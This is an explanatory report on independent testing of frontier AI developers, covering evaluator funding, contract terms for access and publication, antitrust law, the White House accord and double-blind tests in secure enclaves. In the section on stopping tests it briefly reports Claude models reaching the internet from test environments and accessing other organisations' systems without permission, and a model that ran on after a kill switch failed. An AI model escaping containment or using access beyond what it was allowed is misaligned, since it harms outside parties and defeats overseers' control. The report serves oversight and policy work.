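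Researchers disagree about how much being paid by the client distorts ordinary audits. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment with 139 auditors from the largest accounting firms. Some imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and others that they worked for an outside investor. The first group was 30% more likely to approve the same accounts, although no real client was involved. Studies of actual audits are less clear. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. Auditors' concern for their reputations may offset some of the pressure to please clients. Koivula and Tlaie therefore overstate the evidence when they write that research shows a systematic bias towards management.

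The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a random selection of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants reduced their pollution.

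The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a developer's safety precautions are adequate. The result supports a pooled fund most strongly for tests with clear answers, such as the 500 questions.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund of this kind for AI. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. After a set period with one company, an evaluator would have to move to another.

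Charging each company the same percentage of its spending is fair to small companies but gives the largest one more power. Suppose A spends $100 billion, B $40 billion and C $19 billion. At a rate of 0.05%, they would pay $50 million, $20 million and $9.5 million, so A would provide 63% of the money. If A could stop paying whenever it liked, the fund would have a strong reason to avoid offending it. The three should therefore commit their payments several years ahead, and the fund should keep a reserve.

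The pool of evaluators does little good if developers can still choose the least demanding one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. The White House accord leaves the choice to the developers. Its six signatories must each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

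The Council on Foreign Relations would bar industry money from the work of defining what counts as "safe" or "tested", but would let developers pay for shared testing equipment through an organisation such as MLCommons. This is sensible because a company gains less from funding equipment than from funding the people who set the standard it has to meet.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main danger | Best use |
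|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each test | Quick to arrange, and the user pays | The developer hires a lenient evaluator | Small, standard tests with published rules |
| Pooled fund | No evaluator depends on one developer | The largest payer can threaten the whole fund | Regular tests of several developers |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators can publish bad news about any company | Donors may lose interest or have aims of their own | New evaluators and new methods |
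| Government | Can last for years and support legal powers | Politicians may cut the budget or interfere | Security tests and compulsory audits |

### How existing evaluators protect their independence

METR has a long-standing policy of accepting free access and tokens from developers but no other payment for its evaluations. It relies mainly on donations. This keeps it from depending on client fees as Andersen did, but a developer could still hurt METR by cutting off the access it needs for its work, including access for its team inside Anthropic.

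Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It works on standards and policies for auditing but does not conduct audits, so it does not compete with the evaluators whose work it hopes to improve. Its donors have included current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not executives. Such gifts give the companies much less influence than contracts would, though a strict critic might still object to them.

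METR and AVERI both belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Covering all three together is useful because a financially independent evaluator may still see too little of a model or be unable to publish what it finds. The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on it may lose work to one that doesn't, unless developers' customers or the law demand it.

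Anthropic proposes stricter rules for a future licensing system. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, and might have to disclose their funding, shares, board seats and employment. They might also have to wait before taking a job at a company they had examined. Long waits would make recruitment harder, since few people can test leading models and many of them expect to work for a developer at some point. A year is probably a fair compromise for those who lead an evaluation, and junior staff could have a shorter wait.

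### Bodies backed by law

Government AI institutes don't depend on the companies' money, and many already test models before release. They develop common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most still rely on developers' consent. According to ETV Bharat, people in the industry have questioned whether the US institute, CAISI, has enough expertise and money to examine the most complex systems. They have an interest in saying so, since the companies are offering their own body as an alternative, but the government does struggle to match industry salaries.

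New laws could make outside testing compulsory. Illinois passed the first state law requiring large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A proposal in Massachusetts would require evaluations for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The frequency matters because if B releases a new version every month, an annual audit might examine only one version in 12.

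*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that Congress is considering. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Government evaluators would have a clearer duty to the public, but private ones could specialise and might be easier to replace if they did poor work.

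Australia announced a plan for mandatory AI rules on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. Any company that wanted to operate there with the most advanced AI would have to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation of its models. A new regulator would enforce the rules, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet decided which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or how large the penalties would be. It is also unclear who would choose and pay the evaluators.

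Australia can't compel a foreign developer to let evaluators into its offices in San Francisco or Beijing, but it can make evaluation a condition of selling in Australia. A company that objects strongly may decide that a small market isn't worth the trouble. The condition would be more effective if several countries accepted one another's evaluations, because a developer could then satisfy them all with a single test.

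### A monitor for American and Chinese developers

Hassabis wants his standards body to apply to models from any country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reasonably asks why foreign companies would submit to American approval when he offers them only access to the American market, which many Chinese developers could do without. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, but American companies would be just as wary of one led by China. The Council on Foreign Relations says even America's allies may be reluctant to let an American body with industry money set international standards.

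The international network of government institutes would be more acceptable in Europe and parts of Asia, but China was not among its founding members. The United Nations includes both the United States and China, though it has no laboratory that could test a leading model. A commission with equal numbers of American and Chinese appointees would risk the deadlock that crippled inspections in Korea.

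A small technical body in a third country has a better chance of acceptance. Singapore is one plausible host because it has good relations with both the United States and China, and in 2025 it brought researchers from both together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Both governments could approve the director, much as Egypt and Israel do for the Multinational Force and Observers in Sinai, and each could send observers without a veto over findings. Experts from both countries and elsewhere could write the test questions in English and Chinese. The body should employ all its testers directly, because staff on loan from either government would raise the same suspicions of spying that damaged UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq.

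The body could start with models whose weights are already public. These include many of the best Chinese models, which it could run on its own computers without asking permission. The leading American models are mostly available only through APIs, so the body would have to either send its questions to American servers or persuade the companies to accept a double-blind test. If it tested American models through APIs and Chinese models on its own computers, Chinese developers could fairly complain that only the American companies had a chance to see the questions.

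Unreleased models would be much harder for a shared body to test. AVERI has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, the highest of which would be strong enough to support a treaty, but evaluators don't yet have all the methods it would require. A body with early access to every leading model would also be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. And if it found that a model could help someone attack power stations, neither government would want the other to read the report. Each country is likely to keep using its own institute for such tests.

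## Writing the agreement on access, publication and competition law

C may accept the monitor and still refuse to sign the contract. The contract needs to define "reasonable access" and "prompt publication", because developers can easily agree to these terms and then dispute their meaning after a bad score. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest guidance, but it mostly covers one developer at a time, so a test of three rivals needs extra clauses.

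### Which system, when, and with what access

The contract should identify what the monitor is testing by listing the exact model version, the settings, the tools and any filters. The model's name isn't enough, because the developer can change the model and keep the name, and OpenAI points out that performance also depends on the harness.

The agreement must also cover later versions, because companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A test every three months is easy to plan but can miss a major change. A test triggered by a change, such as a large gain in ability, depends on the developer reporting the change. Using both is better than either alone. Letting the developer choose when to test is the worst option, because it can then ask for tests only when it expects to do well.

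A developer may also skip a test. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before release. The institute could not require it to, because the system is voluntary. A contract can at least let the monitor announce that a developer has not submitted a version for testing.

The length of the review period before release is negotiable. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to offer their most powerful models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*.

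Vague wording does the most harm in the access clause. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Evaluators could ask for more, and a developer that refused would have to give a specific reason. An operator running a 500-question test needs far less, mainly the agreed model, enough queries to finish the test and a complete log.

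In return, the developer can log what evaluators do, require them to use its laptops and forbid them to take copies away. These precautions are reasonable, but a developer that controls the evaluators' notes can also see what they suspect.

### Approving a test, stopping it and paying for damage

If A, B and C must approve every test, each can veto the ones it expects to fail. Cybersecurity testers and their clients deal with this by agreeing on rules of engagement beforehand. The three developers could likewise approve the subjects and methods, then let the monitor choose questions within those limits.

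Stopping a test is more urgent, because a model under test can do real damage. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Fladgate reports that in another incident, on 20 September 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Both the monitor and the developer should be able to stop a run immediately, and someone on duty must know how to do it manually. But B could also stop a run because it was going badly. The monitor should decide whether to resume, and should publish how many runs each developer stopped.

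Evaluators also need a safe harbour, which is a promise by the developer not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The promise binds only the developer, so if B's model breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital can still sue the monitor. A fair rule is that whoever controls the test environment pays when the model escapes from it, unless the developer hid a danger it knew about. A small non-profit couldn't pay for a serious accident, so it needs insurance or a promise from the developers to cover its losses.

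### What each party learns, keeps and takes away

Before publication, each developer should see only its own results. According to Fladgate, OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through APIs without retaining each other's data. That promise would protect secrets, but the two companies could hardly settle an argument about a score without records. If a neutral monitor keeps the logs until the time for appeals has passed, the developers can delete their own copies.

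Even then, the monitor may not be allowed to delete everything. A party that expects a lawsuit may have a legal duty to preserve evidence, and a court can order the monitor to hand over its files. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest the evaluator warn the developer where the law allows, so the developer can ask the court to keep the material confidential.

Evaluators shouldn't have to wait for the published report to raise an urgent danger. Under one proposal, they would take serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if the response is poor, and in exceptional cases to the government. METR's report on its March 2026 pilot at Anthropic describes no such procedure, but Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Other companies may be less cooperative, or the repair may be more expensive. The contract should also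 leave evaluators' whistleblowing rights intact.

Any developer should be free to withdraw from future rounds after giving notice, but not from a test that has begun. Its duties to protect secrets and pay its share should continue after it leaves.

### Who sees the results, and who can cut them

A monitor can publish nothing, a bare statement that a test took place, a summary, or a detailed report with its evidence. The bare statement can mislead because readers may assume that any developer that was tested also passed. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter for embedded work. For the 500 questions, a detailed report would give the method, versions, scores and uncertainty, but the questions would stay private.

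The developer should see a draft of its own results first and have a few days to point out mistakes and request redactions. A draft score could move the share price of a listed company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, so the contract should limit who reads the draft and forbid those people from trading the company's shares.

Dario Amodei has proposed four grounds for redaction: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidential information of third parties. Under his proposal, a developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The list is good, but "commercially sensitive" could describe almost any bad score. The contract should limit that ground to technical details that a competitor could use.

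A closed list of grounds for redaction still gives little protection if the developer makes the final decision on what fits it. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. A shared monitor should itself decide what fits the list, subject to appeal. It should mark each redaction, give the ground for it, and say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR did not mark every omission in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

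Some contracts may even let a developer block the findings altogether, as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that this veto could attract reluctant companies, though they want guarantees against it in the long run. It may be acceptable for a first pilot with one developer, but it would ruin a comparison of rivals because the developer with the worst score could always block its publication.

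### Correcting errors and comparing close scores

Private tests contain mistakes, as FrontierMath did. A developer must be able to appeal, but the monitor has to apply each correction to everyone. Suppose developers A and B get 415 and 410 of 500 questions right. A appeals, and the appeal panel throws out ten faulty questions. The monitor had marked A wrong on all ten and B wrong on six. If the monitor rescores only A, A leads by 84.7% to 82.0%. If it rescores both, B has 406 of 490, or 82.9%, and A leads by 1.8 points instead of 2.7.

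The report should also show whether a lead could be due to chance, which the monitor can work out by comparing results question by question. Let b be the number of questions only B got right, c the number only A got right, and n the total number of questions. B's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Suppose A scores 83% and B scores 87%, a lead of 20 questions for B. If b = 45 and c = 25, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. If b = 70 and c = 50, the scores don't change, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, and the monitor should report a tie.

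Three developers make three pairs to compare, so if the models were really equal, the chance of at least one false "winner" could be as high as 15%. The monitor can allow for this by using 98.3% intervals instead of 95% intervals. In the case with b = 45, the interval for B's lead would then be almost exactly 0 to 8 points, which is too close to call with much confidence. The contract should fix these rules before anybody knows the scores, because afterwards the leader will want narrow intervals to confirm its lead, while the other developers will want wide ones.

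### When competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a plain agreement to limit output is one of these.

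Joint testing does not normally breach competition law, because it gives customers information and leaves each developer free to release what it likes. The risk is greater when a test result determines whether rivals may sell their models. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause similar models until somebody has found a way to reduce the danger. The features that would make such a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

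| Arrangement | Risk under US law |
|---|---|
| Developers share a test, the monitor publishes the scores, and each decides alone about release | Low, if the monitor passes no secrets between them |
| Each developer decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain. It is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failure still holds back another's product |
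| Developers agree directly to delay their releases | High. A court might condemn it per se |

Safety may not be an adequate defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat AI differently because a disaster could harm millions of people who never bought the product. But a company that relied on that argument and lost could owe plaintiffs three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities do not.

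Amodei's September essay therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the combination would protect established companies from challengers, but stressed that this was his personal opinion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. Several experts agreed, citing an official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise believes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

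Ferguson's suspicion is well founded where companies want to slow down together, because a delay would suit a market leader that was short of computing power. There is much less reason for it where companies share a test that leaves each of them free to compete. Amodei has a point too, since fear of a lawsuit can discourage even lawful cooperation. In September, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). An FTC promise not to prosecute would not have stopped this private suit. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that stop work when a law requires it are not conspiring.

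### The safety zone that no longer exists

The United States once had a numerical rule for sharing data through a third party. In 1996 the FTC and the Department of Justice said they would not normally challenge surveys of prices and wages among healthcare providers if

- a third party managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic;
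- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, by weight; and
- nobody could identify an individual provider's figures from the result.

Other industries also used this "safety zone" as a guide. The Department of Justice withdrew it in February 2023, calling the guidance outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July.

Broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors lasted a little longer, until the two agencies withdrew them in December 2024. They had included a safety zone for companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* (2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still described it as an open question whether safety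 cooperation needed clearer guidance. For now, companies must rely on the general law and their lawyers' reading of past cases.

A, B and C would have failed the 1996 test anyway, because there are only three of them and the largest of three contributors must supply at least a third of any total. Failing it does not make their project illegal, because some lawful conduct always fell outside the zone. Published scores for products on sale are also less worrying than private exchanges about prices. The monitor is most likely to cause trouble by telling C when B plans to launch or what B's next model can do, so it should keep launch dates as secret as the weights.

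The developers can reduce the risk further. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the authorities of a joint research venture within 90 days generally face actual rather than triple damages, and courts must apply the rule of reason. The law covers some kinds of joint testing, so the three should ask a lawyer whether theirs qualifies. They can also ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge the plan.

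### The European position

Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also forbids agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are indispensable and substantial competition remains. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines have no equivalent of the five-company rule. Under the guidelines, rivals can break the law by passing sensitive information through a third party, but an independent intermediary can make an exchange safer by controlling who sees what. Joint standards are usually acceptable if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, companies may ignore the standard, and access to it is on fair terms.

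Companies can break competition law without fixing prices. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel cars' exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the companies' other technical work, including a standard filler neck for the tank of cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could agree on how to measure a model's safety, but an agreement not to exceed a minimum level of safety would probably be illegal.

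Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said she will invite leading developers to discuss how the EU can support their efforts to slow down, according to Fladgate. Her invitation does not exempt them from Article 101.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg drafted it and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Each of the six companies promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

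The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met officials. By 31 December 2026 each must form its team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

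Because there is no deadline for finishing the audit, an auditor hired on the last day of December might have nothing to report when the board committee meets a month later. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not say who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. The accord also does not establish a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Auditors report to the board committee, so customers may learn very little.

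The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord is still useful to A, B and C if they are among the signatories, because each needs an auditor anyway and could give the monitor that job, but they would have to write the missing terms themselves.

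### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

A good evaluation report may not lead to any change. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

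Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a model change or new safeguard that it attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The study measured what companies documented, which may be much less than what they did. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. The 86% therefore shows how rarely an outsider can find out whether an evaluation made a difference, not the share of risks that companies ignored. A simple clause in the contract can fix that by requiring each developer to publish a reply to every serious finding, even if only to say that it disagrees.

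### A term sheet for A, B and C

The terms below are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt them. They assume that the monitor both holds the 500 questions and runs the test. The process takes at most seven weeks, with 20 working days for testing, five for comments and ten for an appeal. A developer with monthly releases may have replaced the model by then, so an appeal delays only the disputed passage or score.

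| Term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Parties | A, B and C sign identical but separate contracts with the monitor |
| System | The exact version, settings, tools and filters intended for customers. Each developer submits every major release at least 20 working days before launch, and the monitor announces any it skips |
| Access | Enough queries to complete the test, with full logs. The developer answers further requests within two working days and gives reasons for a refusal |
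| Tests | Developers approve the subjects and methods once a year. The monitor chooses the questions and fixes the statistical rules beforehand |
| Stopping | The monitor or the developer under test may stop a run if it sees a danger. It explains why within one working day, and the monitor decides whether to resume |
| Draft results | Each developer sees only its own, and has five working days to report errors or request redactions |
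| Redaction grounds (closed list) | 1. Details that would help someone attack a system or cause serious harm. 2. Unpublished technical methods that a competitor could copy. 3. Personal data or third parties' confidential information. 4. Legally privileged material. Nobody may redact an overall score, a ranking or the number of stopped runs |
| Appeals | The panel has a testing expert, a security expert and a lawyer. All three developers accept each member, and none has worked for a developer in the past two years. The panel decides by majority within ten working days. Corrections apply to every developer |
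| Publication | The monitor publishes on the day of release, or when the comment period ends if that is later. It also publishes how many versions the developer submitted. No developer can block the report |
| Response | The developer replies publicly to each serious finding within 30 days |
| Records | The monitor deletes logs 12 months after publication, unless the law requires it to keep them |
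| Damage | The monitor pays if its test environment fails, up to the limit of its insurance. The developer pays if it concealed a known danger |
| Release | Each developer decides alone when to release. The monitor tells no developer about another's plans |
| Leaving | A developer gives 90 days' notice. The monitor finishes and publishes any test that has begun |

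## Running a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

B's servers could log the 500 questions even if a contract forbids B to keep them. A secure enclave makes such a leak much harder because it is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. B's model can run on the test writer's questions inside the enclave, and only an agreed result comes out, much as a nuclear information barrier shows only a green or red light.

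### How an enclave works

Trask and colleagues explain in their account of the Google DeepMind trial that the protection starts in the chip factory, where the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip, as long as the secret numbers haven't leaked.

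Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key for it and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, then destroys the key when the enclave stops. A data-centre employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to B, so the parties need to know exactly which software is running. As each layer of software loads, the layer below it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip then signs a report of these hashes, which cover everything from the chip's built-in software to the test program. This process is called attestation.

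Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(H(code), n), where sk is the chip's private key, H(code) is the hash of the software, and n is a random number that the checking party has just chosen. Without n, the machine's owner could present an old report from when the machine ran different software.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it stands for. The software therefore needs reproducible builds, which means its makers publish the source code and a build process that always produces the same file. Anyone can then read the code, rebuild it and compare the hashes, so one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

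Before releasing any data, each party makes its own check:

1. It confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. It looks for its own random number in the report.
3. It compares the measurements with the values it expects. It can work these out by rebuilding the software, or get them from somebody it trusts.
4. It encrypts its data with a public key contained in the report. Only this enclave has the matching private key.

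The approved software must also lack the usual ways to access the enclave or send data out. The enclave's operating system doesn't support a keyboard, screen or remote login, and its programs can't freely send messages.

Everyone still has to trust the chip's maker, such as Intel or AMD, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are secret and no outsider can rebuild them. Every customer gets the same version of those layers, so a cloud provider can't use them to target one customer, and a party can refuse a chip running an outdated version. Trask and colleagues conclude that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to read the data. This conclusion holds only if the approved software has no serious bug and nobody mounts a successful physical attack.

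All this protects one customer from the owner of the machine. A double-blind evaluation has two customers who also want protection from each other. If both can read all the code, they only need to agree on it. Two millionaires could find out who is richer by sending their bank balances to an enclave running a short public program. The program compares the numbers, reports the answer and shuts down.

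But B's inference code contains trade secrets, and the test writer may want to hide its grading methods. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code. Even a secret program is built from public elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't reach the network. A checking tool confirms that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, so the other party knows those parts can't carry its data out of the enclave, even though it can't read them.

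### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In summer 2026, AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute each used this method to run one test on a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, a program that handles the exchange of code and approvals.

AVERI drew its questions from a reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate prompts that no model had processed. It used them to try to get the model to help with hazards including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore's context. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor that encrypts its own memory and one NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

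The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares the questions and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
3. Each party requests a signed report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions. A mock model takes the same kind of input as the real one and returns the same kind of output, so the evaluator can write and debug its code without access to the secret.
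5. Each party uploads its code, with any redactions, and its secret files over an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and the result of the check on the redactions, then approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party the two have chosen. It then shuts down.

For its test, AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then graded. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI took no payment and afterwards gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such a report has to be written carefully, because quoting a question as an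 example would reveal it. The published paper describes the arrangement and contains no scores, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only public functions was too much work for the project, so some of Google's proprietary code remained that AVERI could not inspect and the agreed list did not cover. AVERI accepted this, which meant trusting that this code would not leak the questions.

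Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses a private signing key. Google does publish the source code and expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses are more serious together than separately. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this trial the cloud provider, Google, was also the party that was not supposed to see the questions, and it helped verify the enclave. Google had little reason to cheat on a small test of a model that had been on sale for a year. For a ranking against competitors, the monitor would need a neutral host and a way to verify attestation without Google.

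The trial was also easy in one respect, because a single H100 could hold the whole model. Google has described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its 1,000 gigabytes of weights.

### Why agreement takes longer than computing

Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code. They put the extra computing at less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the H100 rather than their own trial.

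In an earlier trial, people's work took up most of the time. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. With everybody on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues). Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total.

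Computing would take a larger share with 500 questions and a modern model. The human work would grow too, because the 2024 trial put no real secrets at stake. With real secrets, lawyers have to settle who pays for a leak, and engineers have to judge code that its owner has partly redacted. Any change to the code also changes its hash, so even a small correction needs new approval. Participants in the 2024 trial asked for something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for secure sites.

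The 2024 trial also protected less. Anthropic could read the UK institute's evaluation code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), and the researcher who wrote the test could see the model's architecture. But it improved on the Gemini trial in that neither the developer nor the evaluator owned the machine or vouched for it, since the enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation.

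### Other methods and their costs

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) measured how much slower a test runs in an enclave than on a trusted third party's ordinary machine. With the small open model Llama2-7B, each question took 0.05298 seconds on the ordinary machine and 0.05354 seconds in an H100 enclave, about 1% longer. Because the slowdown is so small, a monitor has little reason to ask for trust when an enclave could make that trust unnecessary.

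They also tried secure multi-party computation, in which the developer and the evaluator keep their own data and exchange encrypted messages to calculate the result together. Neither has to trust a chip maker. But each question took 12.269 seconds, about 230 times as long as on the ordinary machine, and the whole test of 5,153 questions moved about 199,000 gigabytes between two computers. At that rate, the 500 questions would need about 19,000 gigabytes for a model far smaller than any that A, B or C sells. Both parties must also know the model's architecture, and the efficient version assumes that each runs the agreed code faithfully, either of which rivals would not want to accept.

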